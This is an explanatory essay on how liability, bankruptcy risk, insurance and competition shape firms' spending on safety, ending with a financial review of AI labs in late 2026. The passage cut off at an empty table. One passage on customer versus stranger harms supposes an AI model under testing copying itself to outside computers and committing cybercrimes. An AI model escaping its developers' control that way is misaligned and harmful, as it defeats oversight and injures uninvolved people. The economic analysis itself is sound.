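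Rare disasters also provide too few cases for this kind of study. The data that Rose used contain about 980 airline accidents over 30 years, but only about 120 fatal ones. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 6% difference in accidents between two equally large groups of firms. If accidents happen independently, each group needs roughly 2,200 of them:

difference between the groups = 0.06 × 2,200 = 132

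standard error of the difference ≈ √(2 × 2,200) ≈ 66

The difference is then twice its standard error, about the usual minimum for ruling out chance. No industry could supply thousands of disasters for such a comparison.

Rose dealt with the shortage by combining fatal and non-fatal accidents, assuming that the same process produces both. The assumption is reasonable for aircraft, since luck partly determines whether a bad landing kills anyone, but it may not be reasonable elsewhere.

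In Nie and Zhao's data, Chinese coal mines had over 350 accidents a year from 2003 to 2005 and 84 in 2006, after the authorities raised fines and compensation. But the average accident in 2006 killed 3.2 people, up from about 2. Mines may have found it easier to prevent small accidents than gas explosions, or may have stopped reporting some of the small accidents. In either case, a regulator who counted only accidents would have overestimated how much safer the mines had become.

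The percentages may not apply to rare disasters either. A factory that trims its maintenance budget still does most of its maintenance, so a 5% or 10% rise in injuries is plausible. But a company may have only one small team working on a rare danger, and it can close that team in a single budget round. If nobody else does the same work, the chance of a disaster could multiply instead of rising by a few per cent.

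## When does fear of failure make a firm more careful?

A disaster can destroy the company that causes it, so owners have their own reason to prevent one. That reason is strong when they have a lot to lose and an accident is the most likely way to lose it, but much weaker when the company is about to run out of money anyway. The victims may also be strangers who, unlike lenders, have no contract with the company to protect them.

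### Damages a firm cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such firms take too little care, because damages beyond their means cost them nothing extra. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, even if the danger to others outweighs the benefit. It might then spend too little on running the plant safely.

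Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any accident it causes, however careful it was. If it considers only its own money, it chooses the level of care that minimises

cost of care + chance of an accident × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)

The best level for society minimises the same sum with the whole harm included.

Suppose an accident would cause 1,000 in harm. The probability of an accident is 5% if the firm takes no care, 2% with basic care costing 2, and 1% with full care costing 7. The table shows the sum for society and for three firms.

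| | No care | Basic care | Full care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 50 | 22 | 17 |
| Firm with assets of 300 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Firm with assets of 100 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Firm with assets of 30 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.3 |

Full care is best for society, but none of the firms chooses it. The two richer firms take only basic care, and the poorest takes none.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than it should have. The firm with assets of 300 chooses full care, because spending 7 frees it from any damages, while basic care would cost it 8. The firm with assets of 100 still chooses basic care, which costs it only 4. So a negligence rule can make a firm careful even if it could not pay full damages, as Shavell found, but it doesn't work on the poorest firms. The rule also depends on courts knowing what proper care would have been, which is hard when an industry's safety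 practices are new.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Randolph Beard's point that a judgment-proof firm may spend more on care because part of the money would otherwise go to its victims. If an accident has a 50% chance, half the cost of a precaution in effect falls on the victims. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, almost none of it does, so this discount hardly affects spending against rare disasters.

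### Two ways for a firm to die

In Shavell's model, a firm can lose only the assets it has today. In 2017 the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added the survival motive, so owners also lose future profits if the firm closes or its creditors take it over.

Evans and Gilpatric distinguish two ways a firm can fail. An accident can leave it with damages it cannot pay, or poor profits can leave it unable to pay its ordinary bills. A precaution makes a ruinous accident less likely, but it also uses up money and so makes the firm more likely to fail from poor profits. Owners stop adding precautions when the next one would cost them more, by raising the risk of running out of money, than it would save them.

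Suppose a firm's survival is worth 400 to its owners. A precaution costs 6 and makes the firm 5 percentage points less likely to be destroyed by an accident, so it is worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 to them. The owners of a well-funded firm buy it and gain 14. But suppose the firm is short of cash, and spending the 6 also raises its chance of running out of money by 4 percentage points. This adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 400 = 16. The precaution then costs the owners 22, which is more than the 20 it is worth to them, so they refuse it.

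These figures ignore the overlap between the two risks, which matters most for a firm that is already likely to fail. If the firm had only a 25% chance of surviving even without an accident, the precaution would save its owners about a quarter of 20, or 5. They would refuse to pay 6 for it even if the spending did not make failure more likely.

Fear of failure can therefore make a firm more careful than a rich firm, or less careful than Shavell's model predicts. Suppose the accident would cause 200 of harm, and the 400 the owners could lose is made up of 150 in assets and 250 in future profits. The table compares how four firms respond to the precaution costing 6 and to an equally effective one costing 12.

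| Firm | What the precaution is worth to its owners | If it costs 6 | If it costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could pay the full 200 and carry on | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | Buys | Refuses |
| Has assets of 150 and no future profits, as in Shavell's model | 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 | Buys | Refuses |
| Has 400 to lose and enough cash | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | Buys | Buys |
| Has 400 to lose and is short of cash | 20 − 16 = 4 | Refuses | Refuses |

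Preventing the accident saves its victims 10 on average, so it is efficient to pay 6 to prevent it but not 12. The firm with enough cash takes more care than this, because the accident would cost its owners more than it would cost the victims. Evans and Gilpatric found that care can exceed the efficient level in this way when an accident is the most likely cause of the firm's failure. When poor profits are the more likely cause, care falls below both the efficient level and the level the judgment-proof model predicts.

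A profitable chemical company whose main danger is an explosion should therefore be very careful, but after three years of losses it may not be. In *Debt Matters*, Gilpatric and Butler similarly concluded that the costs of financial restructuring can make a firm either avoid risk or seek it.

The 2017 result assumes that a firm's profits cluster around one typical level. Trout notes that Evans and Gilpatric doubted this assumption for a firm launching a major product, which may succeed or fail outright. In that case, care may rise with the firm's assets over one range and fall over another.

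For example, suppose a firm needs 100 to pay its bills, and its launch will bring in either 300 or nothing. Spending 6 on a safety test won't affect whether the firm survives, so the extra cost of 16 disappears and the owners may well pay for the test. But if the test takes two months and a rival launches first, the chance of success could fall by 4 percentage points, and the owners would again refuse the test. A firm with all-or-nothing prospects might therefore spend generously on safety staff but resist any delay.

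A firm can also reduce its liability without reducing the number of accidents. Trout's example is destroying records of negligence.

### Pollution as bankruptcy nears

Water pollution is a useful test because most of its victims are strangers to the firm. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 American firms that held permits to release pollutants into public waterways and later went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they exceeded their permitted limits rose by 50%. After they filed, the rate returned to its level from well before bankruptcy.

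The increase suggests that fear of failure did not make these firms more careful overall. It fits Evans and Gilpatric's prediction for firms that are failing because of poor profits, but a shortage of cash alone would produce the same increase. The recovery after filing for bankruptcy also fits a shortage of cash, since bankruptcy eases the burden of old debts, but closer court supervision might explain it too.

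Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that American firms had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or in earlier years. Future cash flow did not predict spills, so the spills probably weren't just an early sign of a badly run firm. Spills also rose after events that left firms with less money and fell after events that left them with more, as workplace injuries did.

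Researchers have also studied changes in the law to test whether limits on liability matter. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel linked stronger liability protection for parent companies to a 5% to 9% increase in toxic emissions, mainly from less solvent subsidiaries and those whose parents were at high risk of distress. Companies also invested less in reducing pollution. Akey and Appel found no change in production, so higher output does not explain the increase in emissions.

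A 2008 court decision, by contrast, made it harder for American companies to escape certain clean-up duties by reorganising in bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* found that financially stressed firms with such duties then did more to prevent pollution and emitted less, even though their borrowing costs rose, which should have left them with less money for prevention. Distressed firms evidently respond to a liability if they expect it to survive bankruptcy.

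### What customers will pay for

Trout separates accidents that hurt a firm's customers from those that hurt other people. For example, an AI model that writes software might introduce a fault that shuts down a customer's main systems. In the second kind of accident, a model that a lab is still testing might copy itself to outside computers and commit serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Most of the victims would never have bought anything from the lab.

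Customers may pay more for a safer product, so a precaution can help a firm that is short of cash. Suppose the precaution that costs 6 brings in an extra 8 from customers before the firm's bills fall due. The firm then has 2 more in cash, which makes both kinds of failure less likely. Evans and Gilpatric's model assumes that care always reduces profit. Trout notes that they designed it for pollution, and that this assumption is much harder to defend when the likely victims are customers.

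AI labs have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations, which are made-up claims that a model presents as fact. Unreliable answers keep AI out of important work, such as banks' core operations, so Trout expects a lab that solved the problem to gain a large advantage over its rivals. Users can also compare models through public tests and reviews, so even a lab short of cash has a reason to keep working on the problem.

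Business customers find it much harder to judge what could go wrong once they use a model throughout their operations, which gives labs more room to skimp. An insurer can help by agreeing to cover losses if the product fails. Several insurers were already selling cover for AI failures in 2025, and Trout thought this weakened the case for forcing labs to insure against ordinary product failures.

Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for their own. The main exception is a business that victims could sue in addition to the lab. A bank that lets an AI model move money might insist on strong safeguards if it would have to repay any losses. But the bank gains very little from research that makes models less likely to escape during testing.

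Competition can also discourage research that customers do value. Suppose a safety project costs $100 and adds $1 to the profit on each sale. One company with 200 sales would fund it, but if four rivals each had 50 sales, none would. The problem is worse if rivals can copy the results.

### Could an AI lab pay $20 billion?

In a December 2025 paper, Trout examines how far these ideas apply to the companies developing the most capable AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI but did not fund the research.

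The paper tests whether a lab could pay $20 billion in damages. Trout chose that sum because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company, not because an AI catastrophe is likely to cause that much damage. The data on the labs' finances are from mid-2025, so the results don't establish what any lab could pay now.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since Trout put each company's net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A sudden bill of that size would probably have bankrupted smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. Trout thought that Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. OpenAI might have raised it too, since investors had valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, but those investors might instead have rushed to sell their shares. xAI looked safer than one would expect from its revenue, because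 Elon Musk backed it and it controlled a very large supercomputer.

A start-up's valuation is a weak guide to what victims could collect. It depends mostly on profits investors expect in later years, and a catastrophe could destroy those expectations at the same time as it created the liability. A company such as Microsoft has other businesses that would probably keep earning money.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the most important problem, which contradicts Trout's earlier papers. Trout argues that $20 billion is not very much for most of the leading companies, and guesses that neither Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nor Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies always had to hold that much in cash. That may be right, but it is a guess about two people, and it is little evidence of how smaller labs that could not raise the money would behave.

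The argument from competition is stronger. Labs are racing for a market that their investors expect to be enormous. Spending more on computing power reliably improves their models, but preventing a rare catastrophe gives them no clear advantage over rivals. The founders who build fastest may also be the ones who most underestimate the danger. These pressures would exist even if every lab could pay for all the harm it caused.

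Trout argues that fear of failure makes start-ups less careful. A start-up that grows too slowly can lose its investors and have to close or sell itself, so for many founders falling behind is a more pressing danger than an accident that may never happen. Evans and Gilpatric predict the least care in this situation. However, Trout infers founders' priorities from the start-ups' circumstances and has no direct evidence of how their managers weigh the two dangers.

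An accident could threaten a lab's survival too, especially if governments responded harshly. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. But a lab's own caution only partly protects it from a reaction that affects the whole industry. If five labs were equally likely to cause an accident, each could remove at most a fifth of the danger on its own, and much of the benefit would go to its rivals.

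### Harm beyond any company's means

Even the richest company may be judgment-proof for harms much larger than $20 billion. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a safety measure would reduce its chance by 1 in 10,000. The measure is worth $1 billion to society. If causing the catastrophe would wipe out the lab, the measure is worth $100 million to the owners of a lab valued at $1 trillion, and $5 million to the owners of one valued at $50 billion.

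The richer lab has twenty times as much reason to pay for the measure as the poorer one, but only a tenth as much as society has. Neither lab's owners would lose more from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a $2 trillion one. Better finances can therefore make a lab more careful but still leave it less careful than society needs it to be.

If an accident would kill everyone, a lab's wealth would not affect its incentive to prevent the accident, because nobody would be left to collect damages. The owners would want to save their own lives whether or not the lab was bankrupt. A shortage of cash could still limit their precautions, since they would have to pay for them long before the danger arrived.

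No commercial insurer could cover such a loss. Trout suggests that precautions against smaller catastrophes might also reduce the risk of the largest ones, if both kinds have similar causes. Governments could also charge labs in advance for the risk they create, like a tax. The charge would be hard to set, because a small error in a tiny probability changes the expected cost enormously.

Shavell discusses two other remedies that do not depend on how much a firm could pay afterwards. A regulator can require specific precautions, if it knows which ones are needed. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have little money to lose, because they still fear prison.

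### Reserves and insurance

The simplest way to make a firm able to pay is to require it to hold enough assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that ought to operate. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the average cost is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant reasonably carefully.

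Evans and Gilpatric nevertheless prefer minimum asset requirements to compulsory insurance, because they see financial distress as the cause of the problem. Trout objects that an asset requirement could make the distress worse. Suppose a firm has 30 in cash and fails when it has none left. If the law instead closes it when its cash falls to 20, the firm can lose only 10 before it closes, and spending 6 on a precaution becomes much riskier for the firm.

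That objection holds if the firm has to meet the rule with money it already has. If its shareholders put in another 20, the firm again has 30 to spare, and the extra 20 is available to pay victims. Even then, the rule doesn't make the firm less likely to run out of money.

Compulsory insurance can remove the conflict between safety and survival if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 6 and cuts the chance of causing 200 of harm by 5 percentage points. An insurer covering the full harm would expect to pay out 10 less and could cut the firm's premium by 10. The firm would then have 4 more in cash, so it would take the precaution even if it was short of cash.

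Evans and Gilpatric expected insurance to help less because they thought it delays the cost of liability. Trout's second objection is that insurance also brings part of the cost forward, since the firm pays premiums before any accident. This could help or hurt a distressed firm. If the chance of an accident were still 5% after the precaution, the firm would owe a premium of 10 a year, which could itself bankrupt it.

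Insurance can make a firm less careful if the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company worth $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If better staff training would not reduce its premium, the company has less reason to pay for training than if it were uninsured and could lose its own $200 million. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again found that whether compulsory insurance improves care depends on what insurers can observe. An AI lab's insurer could easily check that the lab had tested a model for dangerous abilities, but not how thoroughly it had tested.

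Trout's third objection is that insurers can do more than change the premium. They can inspect a firm, set safety rules, fund research or refuse to cover it. But ordinary policies in 2025 excluded losses from war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy was largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout recommends requiring labs to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer they jointly own.

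Some evidence for compulsory insurance comes from the oil and gas industry, where an accident or clean-up can cost more than a small producer owns. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes research by the economist Judson Boomhower on how the judgment-proof problem affected the industry. Trout cites the same research as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. But insurers can estimate oil producers' risk from many past accidents, and they have no comparable records for AI catastrophes.

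The law can also make lenders share the liability. A 1996 American law reduced lenders' exposure to the cost of cleaning up property pledged as collateral. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon found that borrowers whose lenders were less exposed then polluted more and invested 14.7% less in equipment to reduce pollution. Lenders therefore appear to restrain borrowers from polluting when the lenders would share the clean-up cost.

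### Liability shared among labs

Another proposal would make the other labs pay for any harm that the lab responsible for an accident could not cover. Suppose an accident does 200 of harm and the lab responsible can pay only 50. Four other labs would then owe 37.5 each. The precaution, which costs 6 and cuts the risk by 5 points, would save each of them about 1.9 on average, or 7.5 in total. If the first lab could not afford it, the other four would gain as a group by paying for it. But no single lab would gain by paying for it alone, so each has a reason to leave the cost to the others.

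For a similar reason, Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough, and points to American nuclear power. Since 1975, the law has required plant operators to help cover very large losses from an accident at any other plant, but they pay only after the accident. The operators did not set up an effective body to police one another until after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They also set up a mutual insurer, which they own and pay premiums to in advance.

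An operator must belong to the industry's inspection body to buy cover from the mutual, and its inspection results affect its premiums. Trout thinks regular premiums encourage caution better than the possibility of a large bill one day. The history is not conclusive, because the accident frightened operators at about the same time as they began paying in advance.

The inspection body has also needed the government's help. In one case, it got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which could revoke the plant's licence. A mutual for AI labs would probably need similar support. The mutual would also give labs influence over their rivals' safety rules and premiums, which they might be tempted to use against a competitor that was running out of money.

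## Are AI labs in financial distress?

None of the leading AI labs appeared to be in financial distress in early December 2026. OpenAI was losing a great deal of money and had begun to struggle to raise as much as it wanted. Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion, and Google and Meta could pay for AI out of their other businesses. Companies that build data centres or supply chips had done most of the borrowing behind the AI boom, and they needed the labs' payments to repay their lenders.

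Anthropic's finances are the best documented of any independent lab's. It published its accounts on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a company must before it sells shares to the American public. An amendment on 2 November added results up to 30 September. OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders rely on journalists who saw its documents or spoke to people who had.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
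|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | Not published | $131.9 billion at 30 September, before the November share sale |
| Borrowing | None at 31 March; a $520 million credit line by July | $6.2 billion of interest-free loans from Amazon |
| Revenue, July to September | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 | Operations brought in $3.9 billion from January to June |
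| Purchase commitments | About $665 billion at 31 March | $895.4 billion at 2 November, including leases |
| Latest fundraising | $11 billion received on 6 November, out of $20 billion sought | $117.6 billion on 20 November |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's balance sheet showed no debt on 31 March and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. The company spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so its main obligations are about $665 billion of purchase commitments, which accountants don't record as debt.

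Bank of America has since given OpenAI a $520 million credit line, a person familiar with the deal told Reuters in July (BNN Bloomberg, *BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, 2026). The report doesn't make clear whether OpenAI has borrowed any of the money, which would cover about four days of its cash burn. The credit line made the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, so total bank lending to the company was probably small too.

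Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that the Financial Times put OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5 billion, including share-based pay. American accounting rules treat share-based pay as an expense, so this figure can fairly be compared with Anthropic's $567 million. But paying staff in shares uses no cash, so that part of the loss did not reduce OpenAI's cash balance.

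Cash burn is a better measure of whether a company can keep operating. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

Nobody outside the company knows exactly how much cash it has, but its fundraising allows a rough estimate. It raised $122 billion in March and $11 billion more in November, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If investors had paid all of it,

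change in cash over 2026 = 122 + 11 − 45 = $88 billion

which would cover more than two years at the burn expected for 2027. But investors may pay for a large round in instalments. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, took out a two-year bank loan in September to fund its investment in OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), which suggests that it still had money to pay in. If only half of the March total had arrived, OpenAI's cash would have grown by $27 billion, or about eight months of burn. In either case it could also draw on whatever it held in January.

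The 2027 forecast is optimistic because it assumes that revenue will triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly moved in two months. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and OpenAI could not cut its costs, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion.

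Investors have become harder to persuade. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company lowered its target to $20 billion when demand was weak, and that investors complained about its spending and unclear accounts. The new valuation is $1.25 trillion, and by early December OpenAI had given investors more time to decide. Borrowing would be expensive because no major agency has rated the company's credit.

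Whether this is a financing constraint depends on which terms we count as reasonable. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion means selling 1.6% of the company. At half that valuation it would mean selling 3.2%, which OpenAI's owners could easily accept. So the slow round may show only that investors think the price is too high. The difficulty is more serious if investors would refuse any price the owners might agree to. One adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients wanted to take part. The $20 billion is also small compared with what OpenAI expects to need. In July it told investors that its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, would total minus $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

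### Anthropic

Anthropic's core business roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's two main reasons for the loss. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead, and recorded a $2.0 billion expense for a programme that matches donations. The donation expense used no cash, and without it Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

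Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments (Parekh 2026, *AI*). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a start-up 10 and may exchange the loan for 5% of its shares. When the start-up is worth 200, those shares are worth 10. If its value rises to 4,000, they are worth 200. The start-up must then record a liability of 200 and a loss of 190, although it has paid nothing. The other shareholders do lose something, because they will own a smaller part of a valuable company, but the recorded loss doesn't bring the start-up closer to default.

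Something similar happened at Anthropic on a much larger scale. Amazon had lent it money in exchange for notes that were supposed to convert into shares, but $6.2 billion could not convert because Amazon is not allowed to own more than 12% of the company (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*).

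The notes are valued at $130.5 billion, almost as much as Anthropic held in cash, but unlike ordinary debt, most of that amount would shrink if the company got into trouble. If Anthropic's value fell by half, the notes would lose roughly half their value too, and the company would record an enormous profit in a terrible year. Only $6.2 billion behaves like ordinary debt, because Amazon could still ask for that amount if the shares became worthless. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes further and treats the notes as already converted for practical purposes.

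Reports also give different figures for how much Anthropic raised when it went public in November, all of them correct, because they cover different shares. Anthropic (2026) first announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81 billion, the figure Landymore gives. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) also included a private sale to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

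| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Shares in the first announcement | 81.3 |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 12.2 |
| Total public offering | 93.5 |
| Private sale to seven companies | 26.0 |
| Everything sold | 119.5 |
| Minus shares sold by existing holders | 2.0 |
| Received by Anthropic, before fees | 117.6 |

The last figure matters most for Anthropic's ability to pay its bills. That figure plus the cash Anthropic held in September comes to about $250 billion, not counting fees or whatever the company has spent or earned since.

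Anthropic will need a lot of that money because it has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the year after 30 September (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue for a year would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments alone.

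Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, existing contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future sales. Anthropic has been offering customers lower prices to sign fixed multi-year contracts.

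A fall in sales could also delay some of Anthropic's promised funding when it most needed the money. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by 2030, but it can delay some of this if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, and the total may shrink because Google bought shares in November. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity it takes.

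### Labs with other sources of money

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Investors could value SpaceX highly even if its AI business lost money, so this mainly shows that xAI has a parent able to raise funds.

SpaceX's AI division also rents chips to a rival, Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the contract's yearly value equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX could lose that income quickly, because Anthropic will be able to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

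Google and Meta are under much less pressure, since both have enough net assets to pass Trout's $20 billion test easily. Google collects large cloud fees from Anthropic, but Cape Fear Advisors put them at only about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which implies that Alphabet takes in roughly $400 billion a year. Meta had signed $65.2 billion of computing contracts by mid-November, a tenth of Anthropic's total on the same count.

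A researcher inside such a company can still run short of money. The parent may prefer to spend its budget on search or advertising, and an AI division has no investors of its own to turn to. But the parent would have the money, so its executives could fix the shortage by changing their decision, without raising new funds.

Smaller labs are more exposed. Mistral, the leading French lab, and Cohere, a Canadian one, failed Trout's test, though we can't tell from that whether either is short of cash today. One failed funding round could hurt them badly, since neither has a rich parent company or anything like Anthropic's reserves.

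### How binding are the commitments?

A purchase commitment is a promise to pay for something the supplier hasn't provided yet. If Microsoft never finishes a data centre, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for it. This is why accountants usually leave the commitment off the balance sheet, and why OpenAI could owe its suppliers almost nothing in March even though it had promised them $665 billion.

The strictness of these promises varies widely. The table shows the terms of Anthropic's largest cloud contracts, as Sean and Zinner describe them.

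| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once fixed periods end in January and March 2027 |

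Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The SpaceX amount is a maximum, and Anthropic might pay only a small part of it. Adding the four figures would therefore overstate what Anthropic has to pay.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tried to sort every lab's contracts by whether they can be cancelled. It counted $671.5 billion for Anthropic and classified $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable and $218 billion as partly cancellable. It counted $730.4 billion for OpenAI, but the termination terms of most of those contracts are secret. OpenAI may therefore be freer than Anthropic to cut its spending, or its contracts may be equally strict.

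A lab with more capacity than it needs could try to rent out the excess. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows that one lab will buy from another. It is harder to tell whether a particular contract allows resale, because Anthropic redacted large parts of the agreements it published, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A lab would also need the money most if demand for AI fell, but many companies would then have spare chips and the price would drop.

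Suppliers may accept smaller payments from a customer that otherwise could not pay at all. Oracle, the software and cloud company, has about $300 billion of contracts with OpenAI. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Oracle would have good reason to accept a lower price or a longer schedule, much as the lenders in the earlier example gained by cutting their claim from 120 to 110.

### What a supplier could claim

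If a lab went bankrupt in the United States, it could ask the court for permission to abandon supplier contracts that neither side had finished carrying out. The law would treat this as a breach of contract, and the supplier could claim damages. A supplier without collateral would share what was left with the other ordinary creditors.

The claim would usually be much smaller than the original commitment, because a supplier that no longer has to serve the lab can sell the capacity elsewhere. Suppose a lab has promised to pay 10 a year for five years and fails after one year. The supplier finds a new customer at 6 a year, so it has lost

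4 years × (10 − 6) = 16

The supplier's claim is 16, down from an original commitment of 50. If ordinary creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar in bankruptcy, the supplier recovers 4 and loses the other 12. If the new customer would pay only 2 a year, the claim would be 32. Claims would be largest after a collapse in demand for AI, when the lab would have the least money to pay them.

How much a creditor can recover also depends on the form of its contract. A company that leased chips to the lab can take them back. Bankruptcy law generally limits a landlord's claim for future rent on a building to between one and three years' worth, so lawyers might argue over whether a data-centre contract was for a lease or a service. Amazon is better placed than most creditors because it can recover its loans to Anthropic by keeping money it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

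Suppliers have more power before bankruptcy than these rules suggest. A cloud company that isn't getting paid can threaten to switch off the computers a lab needs to serve its customers and train its next model. A lab running out of money would probably pay for computing before almost anything else it could postpone.

### Who has borrowed the money?

The labs have little debt partly because their suppliers borrowed instead. A cloud company or developer borrows to build a data centre and counts on the lab's payments to repay the loan. Suppose the owner of a data centre must pay its lenders $10 million a year. If the lab pays $12 million a year to use it, the owner keeps $2 million. If the lab leaves and the next tenant pays only $7 million, the owner is short by $3 million every year and may default.

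Oracle is the clearest case. In November it raised about $10.0 billion from bonds and $9.9 billion from new shares to help fund its OpenAI contract. The bonds pay 7% to 8.65% interest, which is high for a large, established company. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* reports that Oracle says it now has all the money it needs to fulfil the contract. But the price of insurance against an Oracle default reached a record in early December as investors worried about OpenAI, according to Huxiu.

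SoftBank has borrowed to buy shares in OpenAI. It also tried to borrow $10 billion against those shares, but the talks stalled at first. It reopened them in July by offering the banks a corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). The guarantee lets the banks claim against SoftBank itself if the shares lose their value, so they were evidently reluctant to rely on OpenAI's valuation alone.

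Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has taken on some of the same risk by guaranteeing up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI rents. The guarantee makes the project cheaper to finance because lenders can seek repayment from Nvidia. But it depends on Nvidia's ability to pay, and on 25 November the rating agency S&P warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating.

Broadcom, another chip company, has agreed to lend directly to Anthropic by accepting up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying each quarter. Any notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%. If Anthropic uses this arrangement heavily, it will have a large ordinary debt that doesn't shrink when its share price falls.

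Some suppliers are small compared with what they have promised to build. Each year, Anthropic's contract with Nscale, a data-centre company, is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue, and its contract with Akamai, an internet services company, is worth about 39% of Akamai's. Microsoft gets only about 2% of its revenue from Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Nscale might not survive, while Microsoft would have a bad quarter.

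Nobody can calculate the sector's total debt precisely, because some borrowers are private and lenders don't always know which lab will use a building. *Blue Owl’s Stack seeks a $5.9bn loan* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one private borrower, a developer that is owned by an investment firm and was seeking its second large loan within months.

### How quickly could this change?

The table applies the three conditions to the main labs as of early December 2026.

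| | Losing money? | Short of cash? | Close to default? | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
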